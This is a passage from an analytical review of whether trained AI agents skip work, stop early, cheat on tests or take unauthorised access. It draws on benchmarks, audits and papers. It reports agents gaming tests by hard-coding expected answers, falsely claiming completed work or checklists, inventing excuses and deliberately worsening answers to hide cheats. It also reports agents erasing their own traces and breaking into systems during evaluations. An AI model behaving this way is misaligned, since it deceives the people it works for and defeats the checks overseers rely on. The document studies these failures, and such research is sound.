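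Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by standard deviation. They trained a small Qwen model with each algorithm. In both runs, responses grew longer as scores improved. With GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, and wrong answers were much longer than with Dr. GRPO. Because both divisions were removed together, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length. It does show that growing responses aren't enough evidence that a model is learning to think harder.

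*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. In a variant called GSPO, which weights whole responses instead of single tokens, the push from right answers is stronger and responses keep getting shorter. So two developers with the same model, tasks and reward could get opposite trends in effort because they chose different algorithms.

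Dividing by the standard deviation also affects effort if each step carries a penalty. Suppose a model fails a task twice, once after 10 steps and once after 30, and each step lowers the score by 0.01. The scores are −0.1 and −0.3, which give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a correct and an incorrect answer with scores of 1 and 0. On a task that the model never solves, attempts differ in score only because of their length, so this formula rewards failing quickly as strongly as it would reward succeeding. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this, because every failure then scores 0.

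### Lazy agents in teams

An agent can become inactive even if training doesn't penalize effort. In multi-agent RL, where several agents learn to work together, researchers call this the lazy-agent problem, a name that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues. The problem is a failure of credit assignment, the task of working out which actions led to the result.

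Suppose two agents share one reward, and the first has learned to solve 80% of tasks alone. The second is unskilled, and its attempts to help get in the way, so the team solves only 70%. Training therefore makes those attempts less likely, and the second agent never gets the practice that might have raised the team's success to 95%. It learns to do nothing and receives the same reward as its partner.

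Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found an example of reduced effort in language models, described in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. One agent plans and monitors the work, and another carries out the reasoning. They take turns, and both get credit for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank output or just summarized what the planner had written.

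The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's text and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. The reasoning agent had considerable influence before training and much less afterwards. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so the loss of influence is better evidence than the drop in accuracy. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

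They trace the problem partly to another division, by the number of turns. If two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn in the shorter one gets three times the weight in the training update. Conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so training reinforced the laziness along with the success. Removing the division helped but didn't fully solve the problem, which suggests that sharing the credit also contributed.

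This is weak evidence for a general preference for doing little work, because both agents are the same model with different instructions. The model did almost nothing in one role but nearly all of the reasoning in the other.

Rewards can also cause the opposite failure, in which an agent recruits more helpers than it needs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists two recurring problems in such systems: helpers that free-ride, and lead agents that start helpers with nothing useful to do because they earn a bonus for parallel work. When the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot trained its K2.5 model, it rewarded the lead agent for starting helpers, so that it would try delegating at all, and for subtasks the helpers completed, so that it wouldn't start them pointlessly. The team phased out both rewards during training. It also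 counted only the steps on the longest chain of work, so three helpers working in parallel for ten steps each would count as ten steps, not thirty. The number of helpers an agent recruits under such a scheme depends heavily on how its developers reward delegation and count the helpers' steps.

### What a cost does to the hub

The same is true of the example in which an agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a hub from which it can choose B, C or D. With no cost, 3/4 of reward functions favor the hub. Suppose going there costs c, and each outcome's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The hub is then the better choice only if the best of B, C and D beats A by more than c. For a given reward a at A, the chance of this is 1 − (a + c)³, and averaging over a gives

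$\int_0^{1-c} \left(1 - (a+c)^3\right) da = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$

The last term is tiny unless c is large, so each 0.1 increase in c lowers the share of reward functions that favor the hub by about ten percentage points. The share is 65% at c = 0.1 and falls to one half near c = 0.25, which is also the average advantage of having three outcomes to choose from instead of one. It is about 27% at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 1. A bonus for going to the hub raises the share. If the agent earned a bonus of 0.1, as a lead agent might for starting a helper, the share would be about 84%.

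Whether such an agent gathers options by default or takes the easy route therefore depends on the size of the penalty per step, and neither tendency follows from reward maximization alone. The penalty also has a much larger effect on acquisition that takes many steps. At 0.01 per step, about half of these agents go to a hub 25 steps away, while 70% still go to one that is five steps away. A penalty large enough to deter an agent from a long project of building up resources might do little to stop it from using a password it finds in an open file.

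## Whether agents do less work than they are asked to

Step penalties, context limits and lenient graders can teach an agent to stop early, while other features of training teach it to carry on. Users report both behaviors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Nolan about a user who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go through 80 files one by one, flagging problems and fixing what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11.

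The agent could open files, since it opened 11, but it may have lost track of its list partway through. The story doesn't include the log that would show whether it did. Saving effort also explains the 69 unopened files better than it explains the report, since admitting to 11 would have taken fewer words. An agent minimizing effort would write the longer report only if training had taught it that a shorter one would not be accepted. Russell was passing on one user's experience, and we don't know how many similar jobs went well.

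### A change of setting that looked like laziness

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published much more evidence on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her audit covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or changing a file). Claw Times, relaying a report in The Register, says the agent's average number of reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that searched the agent's messages for telltale phrases flagged nothing before March 8, then about ten messages a day until the end of the month.

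Few of those flags were early stops. The anonymous website Knowledge Space breaks down 173 flags over 17 days. Only 18, about one a day, were for phrases like "good stopping point", while 73 were for disclaiming responsibility ("not caused by my changes") and 40 were for asking permission to go on. Asking permission also halts the work, so a broader count of interruptions would be 58, or between three and four a day. The breakdown is incomplete, because the categories the site lists add up to only 149. A phrase is also weak evidence by itself, because some bugs do predate the agent's changes.

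The figures on reading are stronger evidence. Knowledge Space reports that the share of edits made with no prior read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, which is hard to see as an improvement. It also reports a lower average amount of reading, but that could mean greater efficiency, because an agent that already knows a project needs to read less of it.

In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the audit, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, so anyone analyzing saved transcripts might conclude that the model had stopped reasoning when it hadn't. This weakens the audit's claims about how deeply the model thought, but doesn't affect its counts of reads and edits. The problem is greater because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report by analyzing its own logs, according to a line that one commenter quoted from it.

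Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which lowered scores on one of its tests by 3%. It reversed all three changes by April 20.

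InfoQ says that the symptoms in the audit closely match these three causes, but only the lower default effort fits the dates well. The bug appeared 18 days after the flags began, and the instruction to be brief came after Laurenzo had published. But a commenter in the Hacker News thread who claimed to have written the report said that the decline also occurred at maximum effort. Another user found that raising the effort and turning off adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, restored the old performance. Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default in February, when it released Opus 4.6, but didn't list it as a cause. Some of the audit's earliest logs may also come from a previous model.

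InfoQ says the changes Anthropic described left the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, untouched. If so, the same trained model can work more or less carefully depending on the setting, instructions and memory that a product gives it. The claim that agents "default" to little effort would then have to be narrowed to say that an agent does less than its setting calls for. The audit can't test this narrower claim, because nobody had specified how many files an agent should read at medium effort.

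An agent may also do less work because people have limited its effort. Some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for other projects, which the company denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic said most users stayed on the medium setting even after it added notices that they could change it. Users who never looked at the setting could easily have mistaken a product decision for laziness in the model.

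### Excuses, checklists and the context limit

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives no counts, but it describes his repeated attempts to make agents finish their work. He first instructed Opus 4.5 to be thorough and to overcome its bias toward stopping early, but it often didn't follow these instructions. He then made it go through an exit checklist and start a second agent to review the result. When the reviewer found something missing, the first agent would cite time constraints that didn't exist. Finally, he wrote a script that let the agent exit only after declaring the checklist complete, and it sometimes declared this falsely. Giving it a budget didn't help, because it used the budget as a reason to stop.

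Greenblatt's final arrangement resembles the test of asking an agent to try harder and seeing whether it does better. It split projects into smaller tasks and had other agents look for gaps. This mostly solved the problem, though it made the work slower and the results more bloated. The models could therefore have done at least some of the work they had been leaving out. However, smaller tasks are also easier to keep track of, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the problem came from agents losing track of what they had to do.

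Agents didn't always skip the laborious parts of a task. Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for something, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model presented this as an "additive approach". It had written a lot of unused code but avoided switching the program over to it, the one step that might have caused a visible failure. That fits apparent-success-seeking better than a wish to save work.

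The amount of context already used also seemed to affect when the models stopped. Opus 4.5, which could process 200,000 tokens at once, often finished just before it ran out. Opus 4.6 could process a million but tended to stop around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suspects a learned tendency to avoid the limit. That would explain Opus 4.5's behavior well, but Opus 4.6's less well, because Opus 4.6 often had at least 300,000 tokens left.

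Opus 4.6 skipped parts of the task unless Greenblatt gave it a very thorough checklist, and then it spent too long on steps that achieved nothing. He found no prompt that reliably avoided both problems. An agent that strongly preferred to do little work should have rushed through the checklist.

Greenblatt let his agents run for long periods without supervision, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. He also thought it about 70% likely that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks.

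### Giving up on experiments

Research projects give agents many chances to stop too soon, because experiments take hours and often fail. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks in language-model research. In one run, an agent with about 21 hours left was training a model, which would take about 10 hours. It decided that progress was too slow, stopped the training and looked for a simpler method, which led to a worse result.

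Wu and colleagues call this impatience. It differs from laziness because waiting would have taken the agent almost no work. The test environment included a sleep command for this purpose, and killing the run meant the agent had to set up another. It had misjudged how much time it had, or how much it needed. GPT-5 had a related problem in the same tests. Once training began, it issued commands in a rapid loop instead of waiting, which ended its runs early. Both cases involve models from 2025. Wu and colleagues chose the first as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common impatience was.

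*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behavior in a system of agents that has run research projects in more than ten fields. The agents would drop an idea after one negative result, although first experiments often fail because of a bug. After several failures, they might announce that a project was ready to write up while key experiments were still unfinished. Once, the system lost a night of computing time waiting for a human decision that it didn't need.

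Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of motivation. However, they give the same explanation for agents that kept running training rounds with the same method and settings until a person ordered them to try something else. An agent that wanted to save effort would have no reason to run the extra rounds. Poor judgment about which experiment to run next would fit both failures better, since it could lead agents to abandon some approaches too soon and others too late. Sun and colleagues give no counts for either failure.

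They do cite a count from another benchmark, DeployBench, in which 97 of 154 failures (63%) occurred because the agent stopped after checking its work against a weaker target than the task required.

### Working past a correct answer

Agents that fix bugs often keep working after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step an agent took and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw those tests. This let the researchers find the first step, F, at which the fix was correct, and compare it with the step S at which the agent stopped. The share of the run that came after the correct fix is

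$\dfrac{S - F}{S}$

In the main experiments, which used two open models on two sets of tasks, the median share in successful runs was between 35% and 60%. Newer commercial models behaved similarly. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then took 10 more steps. GPT-6 Luna took 6 more.

The agents spent about half to two thirds of the additional steps on tests and other checks, and most of the rest looking through the code. They couldn't know that they had already succeeded, so much of this was reasonable. The table shows what would have happened if each agent had submitted its first edit. It covers only runs in which the agent produced a correct fix at some point.

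| Model and set of tasks | First edit was correct | Final version was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 82% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 96% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48% | 92% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 38% | 96% |

Continuing after the first edit was therefore worthwhile overall, even though 1% to 8% of these runs ended with the agent having broken a working fix. The steps after the first correct fix couldn't improve the score, but an agent would need a better way to recognize success before it could skip them.

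The results count against the idea that agents stop as soon as they have something to submit, but they don't rule out that agents often stop too early. An agent that gives up before finding a correct fix has no termination lag to measure, so this method wouldn't detect that it stopped too soon. Qwen3-Coder solved only 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 22.3% of those in SWE-bench Multilingual, and some of its failed runs may have ended too early.

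Users can also pay for more work than a task needs. The 42-fold difference in cost between effort settings was an extreme case, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* also reports more typical increases. On terminal tasks that a model solved at every setting, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by about 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Extra effort didn't reliably help on other tasks either. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol on 89 tasks at extra-high effort, it solved five that it had failed at high effort but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, so chance could explain these changes.

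One method was to start at the lowest setting and move to the highest only if a check showed that the answer was wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. It requires a reliable check, though, and the models couldn't reliably choose the right setting from the task description alone.

### Difficulty, checking and length

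Anthropic's guide to Claude Code offers a simple explanation for much of this. The agent stops when the work looks done. If it can run a check, such as a set of tests, it keeps working until the check passes. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own impression of the work. This would explain why agents keep testing a small bug fix but leave gaps in a loosely specified research project. It would also explain some endless runs, because the agent will never stop if the check can't pass.

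Whether agents can check their work can't fully explain how much of it they do. Agents in InnovatorBench could submit their work several times for immediate scoring, but one still abandoned a training run it had time to finish. Agents in DeployBench also ran checks, and stopped because the checks were too easy. The key factor is whether an agent's check measures what the user wanted.

Difficulty also seems to matter. The highest effort setting nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 5's verification steps on terminal tasks it solved with or without that setting, but on tasks it failed either way, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. Most of the extra checking therefore went to work that was already good enough. The model may take less care when a task is too hard for it, or it may have less to verify when it never gets a program running.

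*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported a more direct sign of giving up. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where they started to fail completely, they began to reason less, even though they had tokens left. We would expect this from an agent that stops once further work seems unlikely to succeed.

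Critics replied that the test was partly at fault. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and the models had to write out every move. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short because of its length. A model that declines to write out tens of thousands of moves may still know the method. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, and stopping early on an impossible puzzle is the right choice. These objections make the study poor evidence about the limits of reasoning, but an agent that knows the method and won't write out the answer is still doing less than it was asked to.

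When agents fixed a bug successfully, they didn't consistently stop sooner on harder tasks. Qwen3-Coder's success rate was about half as high on SWE-bench Multilingual as on SWE-bench Verified, but the share of each successful run that came after the correct fix was nearly the same, at 37% and 35%. For Laguna-XS.2, the share was 54% on the harder set and 60% on the easier one. If difficulty makes agents quit, it may do so mainly in failed runs, which these figures exclude.

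Hard tasks tend to be long, and long tasks are often hard to check. Greenblatt's projects were hard, long and hard to check, so his experience can't show which of these made the agents stop. A tester could separate them by giving an agent 20 or 200 easy or hard invoices, with or without a program that checks each result. If agents finish 200 easy invoices with the program but stop after 60 without it, the missing check made them stop. If they stop after 60 either way but always finish 20, length is the better explanation. None of the studies above varied these conditions separately.

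### What complaints can and can't count

Complaints may indicate whether agents more often do too little or too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They found 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling a task it had been given, with 6,623 separate complaints among them. Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15.4% of the complaints, and agents that stopped before finishing accounted for 4.5%.

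Both figures are shares of complaints. They don't show how often agents run on pointlessly or stop early, because nobody knows how many tasks the people posting had given their agents. The categories may also understate early stopping. Another 10.3% of the complaints were about agents that reported doing things they hadn't done, and the 80-file job would probably belong there. Adding those to the early stops gives 14.8%, close to the 15.4% for running on.

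An agent can also keep running without working hard. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Complaints about wasted resources and badly timed stopping were most common in communities where people run models on their own computers, and Mittal and colleagues suggest this may be because those setups are smaller and less stable. An agent stuck in a loop is evidence against the least-effort view only if it could have stopped.

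Users also notice some failures much more easily than others. Suppose agents run on too long and stop too early equally often, but users notice and report 85% of the overruns, which show up on the bill, and only 25% of the omissions. Complaints about overruns would outnumber complaints about omissions by 3.4 to 1, the same ratio as between the 15.4% and the 4.5% on Reddit.

Reddit posts can't be used to calculate failure rates, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each of them descriptions of five kinds of failure. Of the 17 who were shown a description of agents running on without progress, 11 had experienced it. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the number of complaints on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many people in the survey had experienced the failure (the correlation was 0.03). The survey is better evidence of how widespread each failure is, but it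 recorded only whether people had ever experienced it, so someone whose agent stopped early once in a thousand tasks would give the same answer as someone whose agent did it every day.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March. Even with access to its own systems, it had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic described the bug in idle sessions as a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in his own *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Two people using the same model in the same week could therefore have had very different experiences, depending on their habits.

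An anecdote can establish that a failure happens, and a detailed one can help explain why. To measure how often it happens, someone would have to pick jobs at random, including those nobody complained about, and compare the work the agent did with the work it was given. This would be fairly easy for jobs like the one Russell described, because a log can show which of the 80 files the agent opened. It would be much harder for a research project that an agent has declared finished, because someone would first have to decide which experiments were missing.

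## Whether shortcuts save effort

Sometimes an agent reports a job as finished because it found a way around the work, as titotal's mice found a way around the maze. But a shortcut saves effort only if it takes less work than what the agent would have done otherwise, which might have been to give up.

### Blocks, a boat and a paused game

The standard examples of reward hacking are older than language-model agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 of them. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which was much easier than stacking it. In another, people judged whether a simulated claw had grasped an object, and the claw learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it.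 The claw still had to move into position, but it avoided the harder task of grasping the object.

The paused game is a less clear case. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, presented a program that plays Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Pausing takes almost no work, but a program that minimized effort could have paused at the start. The program wasn't trained by RL. It inferred a measure of progress from a recording of a person playing, then searched for button presses that increased that measure. Pausing prevented a loss that would have undone its progress.

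In the racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent found a shortcut that saved it no work. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by getting closer to the finish. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, and it found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), it scored about 20% more than human players while crashing and catching fire. The lagoon may have offered more points per second of steering. If the reward had been capped at 1,000 points, an agent minimizing effort could have used the lagoon to reach the cap sooner and stop, but the reward had no cap, so the boat kept circling.

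Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker algorithm would miss. Such a solution is hard to discover, even if the agent can carry it out with little effort once it knows how.

### Three explanations for a cheat

An agent might cheat because cheating was easier than doing the work, because it had no other way to score, or because training had rewarded similar cheating. More than one of these can be true, but they make different predictions about what happens when a tester varies how much work an honest solution takes. Suppose the agent knows a cheat that takes 60 steps, and both the cheat and an honest solution would earn full marks.

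| Situation | If it cheats to save work | If it cheats only when nothing else scores | If training rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution takes 20 steps | Works honestly | Works honestly | May cheat anyway |
| Honest solution takes 200 steps | Cheats | Works honestly | May cheat |
| No honest solution, and the agent can stop without penalty | Stops | Cheats | Cheats, unless training also rewarded stopping |

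When an agent cheats even though cheating takes more work than the honest route, that is good evidence of a trained habit. Cheating on an impossible task is evidence that the agent isn't trying to save work, provided it could have stopped instead. Researchers have rarely counted the steps on both routes, so most of the evidence is about when and how often agents cheat.

### Cheating on long tasks

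For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation organization METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful on the longest tasks.

The share of successes that come from cheating depends on how often agents succeed honestly. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass in 5% of attempts, whatever the length of the task. Cheating then accounts for 9% of its apparent successes on short tasks if it solves half of them honestly, and a third on long tasks if it solves only a tenth of them honestly.

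However, agents do seem to cheat more often on harder tasks. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Companies report much lower rates because, according to 80,000 Hours, cheating becomes this common only on very difficult or impossible tasks.

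METR (2026) later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts left no data for several long tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every attempt at them. These results don't show whether Sol was avoiding long work or was unable to do it.

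Comparing models on the same tasks helps separate the effect of the task from that of the agent. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 software projects that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. They tested 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Across 1,300 runs, agents took at least one step toward cheating in 13.8% and submitted work containing a clear cheat in 10.2%. The checks caught all 132 submissions with a clear cheat, so none earned a reward.

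GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. All three worked on the same projects, so the amount of honest work required can't explain the difference. Easy projects don't explain Opus 4.7's low rate either, because no combination completed even 30% of its runs. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

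Token counts are weak evidence of how hard an agent worked, because most of the tokens were earlier text that the scaffold fed back to the model. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens where cheating was more common. Its median was 0.4 million tokens per run in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's own Codex. Among the failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified, 57% of those in Terminus 2 involved cheating, compared with 24% in Codex. But Opus 4.7, which hardly ever cheated, also used fewer tokens in Terminus 2, about a fifth as many as in Claude Code.

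### When no honest solution exists

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. A model could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures how often it cheated. In the first version, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects but 2.9% of tasks that asked for a single function.

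In the main experiment, cheating could help an agent finish sooner, because after a failed submission it received the test results and had to try again, up to a limit. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run immediately by flagging a faulty task for a person. With this option, the cheating rate on the software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3.

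The least-effort view predicts this result, because flagging the task had become the quickest way to finish. But the new option also made it clearer that reporting a fault was acceptable, which may have mattered more than the effort saved. Claude Opus 4.1 could flag the task just as quickly, but its cheating fell much less.

Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. If they cheated mainly to avoid hard work, we would expect the opposite. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a lot of code even to cheat on a hard task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 tasks, found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. These findings are compatible if the tasks in the later study had honest solutions, because cheating can then save the work of finding one, and hard tasks take more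 of that work. Cheating on an impossible task doesn't save this work, since there is no honest solution to find.

Some of ImpossibleBench's tasks are also faulty in ways Zhong and colleagues didn't intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and excluded 54 of the 348 software-project tasks with a changed answer and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. The exact cheating rates on those tasks are therefore less reliable than the large differences between conditions.

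*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the single-function tasks on newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), the stronger Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%), and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). In every case of cheating, the task had one changed answer and the model adjusted its solution to match it.

Such a cheat saves little or no effort. The solution still has to pass all the other tests, so the agent normally has to solve the problem and then add an exception. Submitting the solution without the exception would take slightly less work, although the failed test might lead to more attempts. In the invoice example, the agent has checked all 200 invoices and then changed one result to match a mistake in the answer key.

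The agents also cheated early, not as a last resort. The median cheat came on the fourth of a possible 30 turns, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the exception into its first version before running any tests. A series of failed tests didn't make cheating more likely.

Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with one changed answer. When Ghosh added an instruction not to write special cases to pass tests, it cheated on one. When he instead added "This session is recorded.", it cheated on six. Neither sentence made cheating more work or provided an honest way to pass, so saving effort and lacking an honest option can't fully explain the original 22. Sonnet solved about as many of the unaltered tasks as before, which suggests that the extra sentence didn't make it work less.

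When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted to all 55 cheats. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52, although one sentence would have been enough. 80,000 Hours reports, from OpenAI's documentation, that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. The amount of writing can't explain this result either, because admitting failure would have been about as short.

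### How much work a cheat replaces

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tested directly whether cheating takes less reasoning. They trained small models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate flaws, such as a correct answer hidden in the question. They then cut the models' reasoning short at different points, made them answer immediately, and recorded the average reward. If r(x) is the average reward after a fraction x of the reasoning, the model's score is

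$\int_0^1 r(x)\,dx$

For example, a model that earns nothing before the 10% point of its reasoning and the full reward from then on scores 0.9. A model that needs 80% of its reasoning to earn the reward scores 0.2.

The models that had learned to cheat could earn the reward early in their reasoning, while honest models needed nearly all of it. But the cheating models usually kept reasoning anyway, so the length of their reasoning didn't distinguish them from honest models. Sometimes they wrote a plausible derivation of an answer they already had. The reward depended only on passing the check, so they gained nothing by stopping sooner. The one exception was a very small model that learned to skip its reasoning entirely on programming tasks.

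Results on longer tasks are similar. *BenchShield* (2026) found cheating in 314 of 456 agent runs and reports that agents did legitimate work before they cheated. Cheating at that point could save at most the work that remained.

Hiding a cheat takes additional work. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained the answers to its task and then made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious. Another model judged a cryptographic puzzle too difficult to solve, so it tricked the checker and designed the cheat to remove its own traces. An agent that wants to look successful has an obvious reason to hide its cheating, but an effort minimizer would do so only if it expected to lose the reward otherwise. Cheating and hiding it could still take less work than doing the task honestly. Without an estimate of the honest work, we can't rule that out, even for cheats as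 elaborate as the break-ins during OpenAI's security evaluation.

### Cheating that training has rewarded

Studies disagree on whether stronger models cheat more, as we would expect if cheating simply became easier as models improved. Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that they generally did, but in Ghosh's tests Sonnet cheated far more than either the stronger Opus or the smaller Haiku. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents' programs did on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests that combined the same features, and found a larger gap for smaller models. This gap is a less direct measure of cheating, because a weak model can also produce it by honestly writing code that handles simple cases but fails on complicated ones.

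The type of training seems to matter more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found higher cheating rates in models trained mainly by RL to reason, such as o3, than in models whose developers had combined RL with broader training for safety and helpfulness. Cheating generally increased as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven, and it increased faster in the models trained mainly by RL. Much of the increase came at the fifth step. Agents could check their own results through the fourth step, but the fifth and sixth depended on data or calculations that only the grader had. So the increase may have come more from agents being unable to check their results than from the added work.

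Those groups of models differ in many other ways, so following the same model through training gives better evidence. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) followed four models that could earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks. All four learned to cheat during RL. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that research agents rarely cheated when told not to. Those agents weren't being rewarded for cheating as they worked, which could explain why the instruction was more effective.

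Training on impossible tasks can turn the only way to score into a habit. *hacktrace* (2026) trained models on some problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass, and used a detector to penalize suspected cheating. The reward can be written as

$R = \text{pass} - \lambda d$

where "pass" is 1 or 0, d is the detector's average suspicion, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The detector gave successful cheats an average of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16. With λ at 0.5, a cheat earned 0.56 and a failed attempt earned −0.08. If the detector's scores stayed the same, λ would have to exceed about 1.4 before failing honestly paid better than cheating. Below that, every such problem teaches the model to cheat even though the detector is working well. Developers could avoid this by removing the impossible problems from training or by rewarding agents for reporting them.

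## Whether trained agents take resources they were not given

An agent can cheat without acquiring anything, for example by writing an exception into its own code to pass a faulty test. If it instead finds the answers on a server it wasn't supposed to reach, it also gains access that it might keep. The expansion view predicts that agents will gain unauthorized access on many kinds of task, and for benefits beyond the current score. The evidence comes from two controlled tests and from unplanned incidents.

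### Scoring what a model writes about power

If RL makes models seek power, later versions of a model should show more signs of it than earlier ones. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), using a small version of Olmo 3, from the same family of open models in which vigji found no growth in reward-seeking. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. One was saved after the model had learned to imitate example answers, one after preference training, and 13 during RLVR. The last was the finished model.

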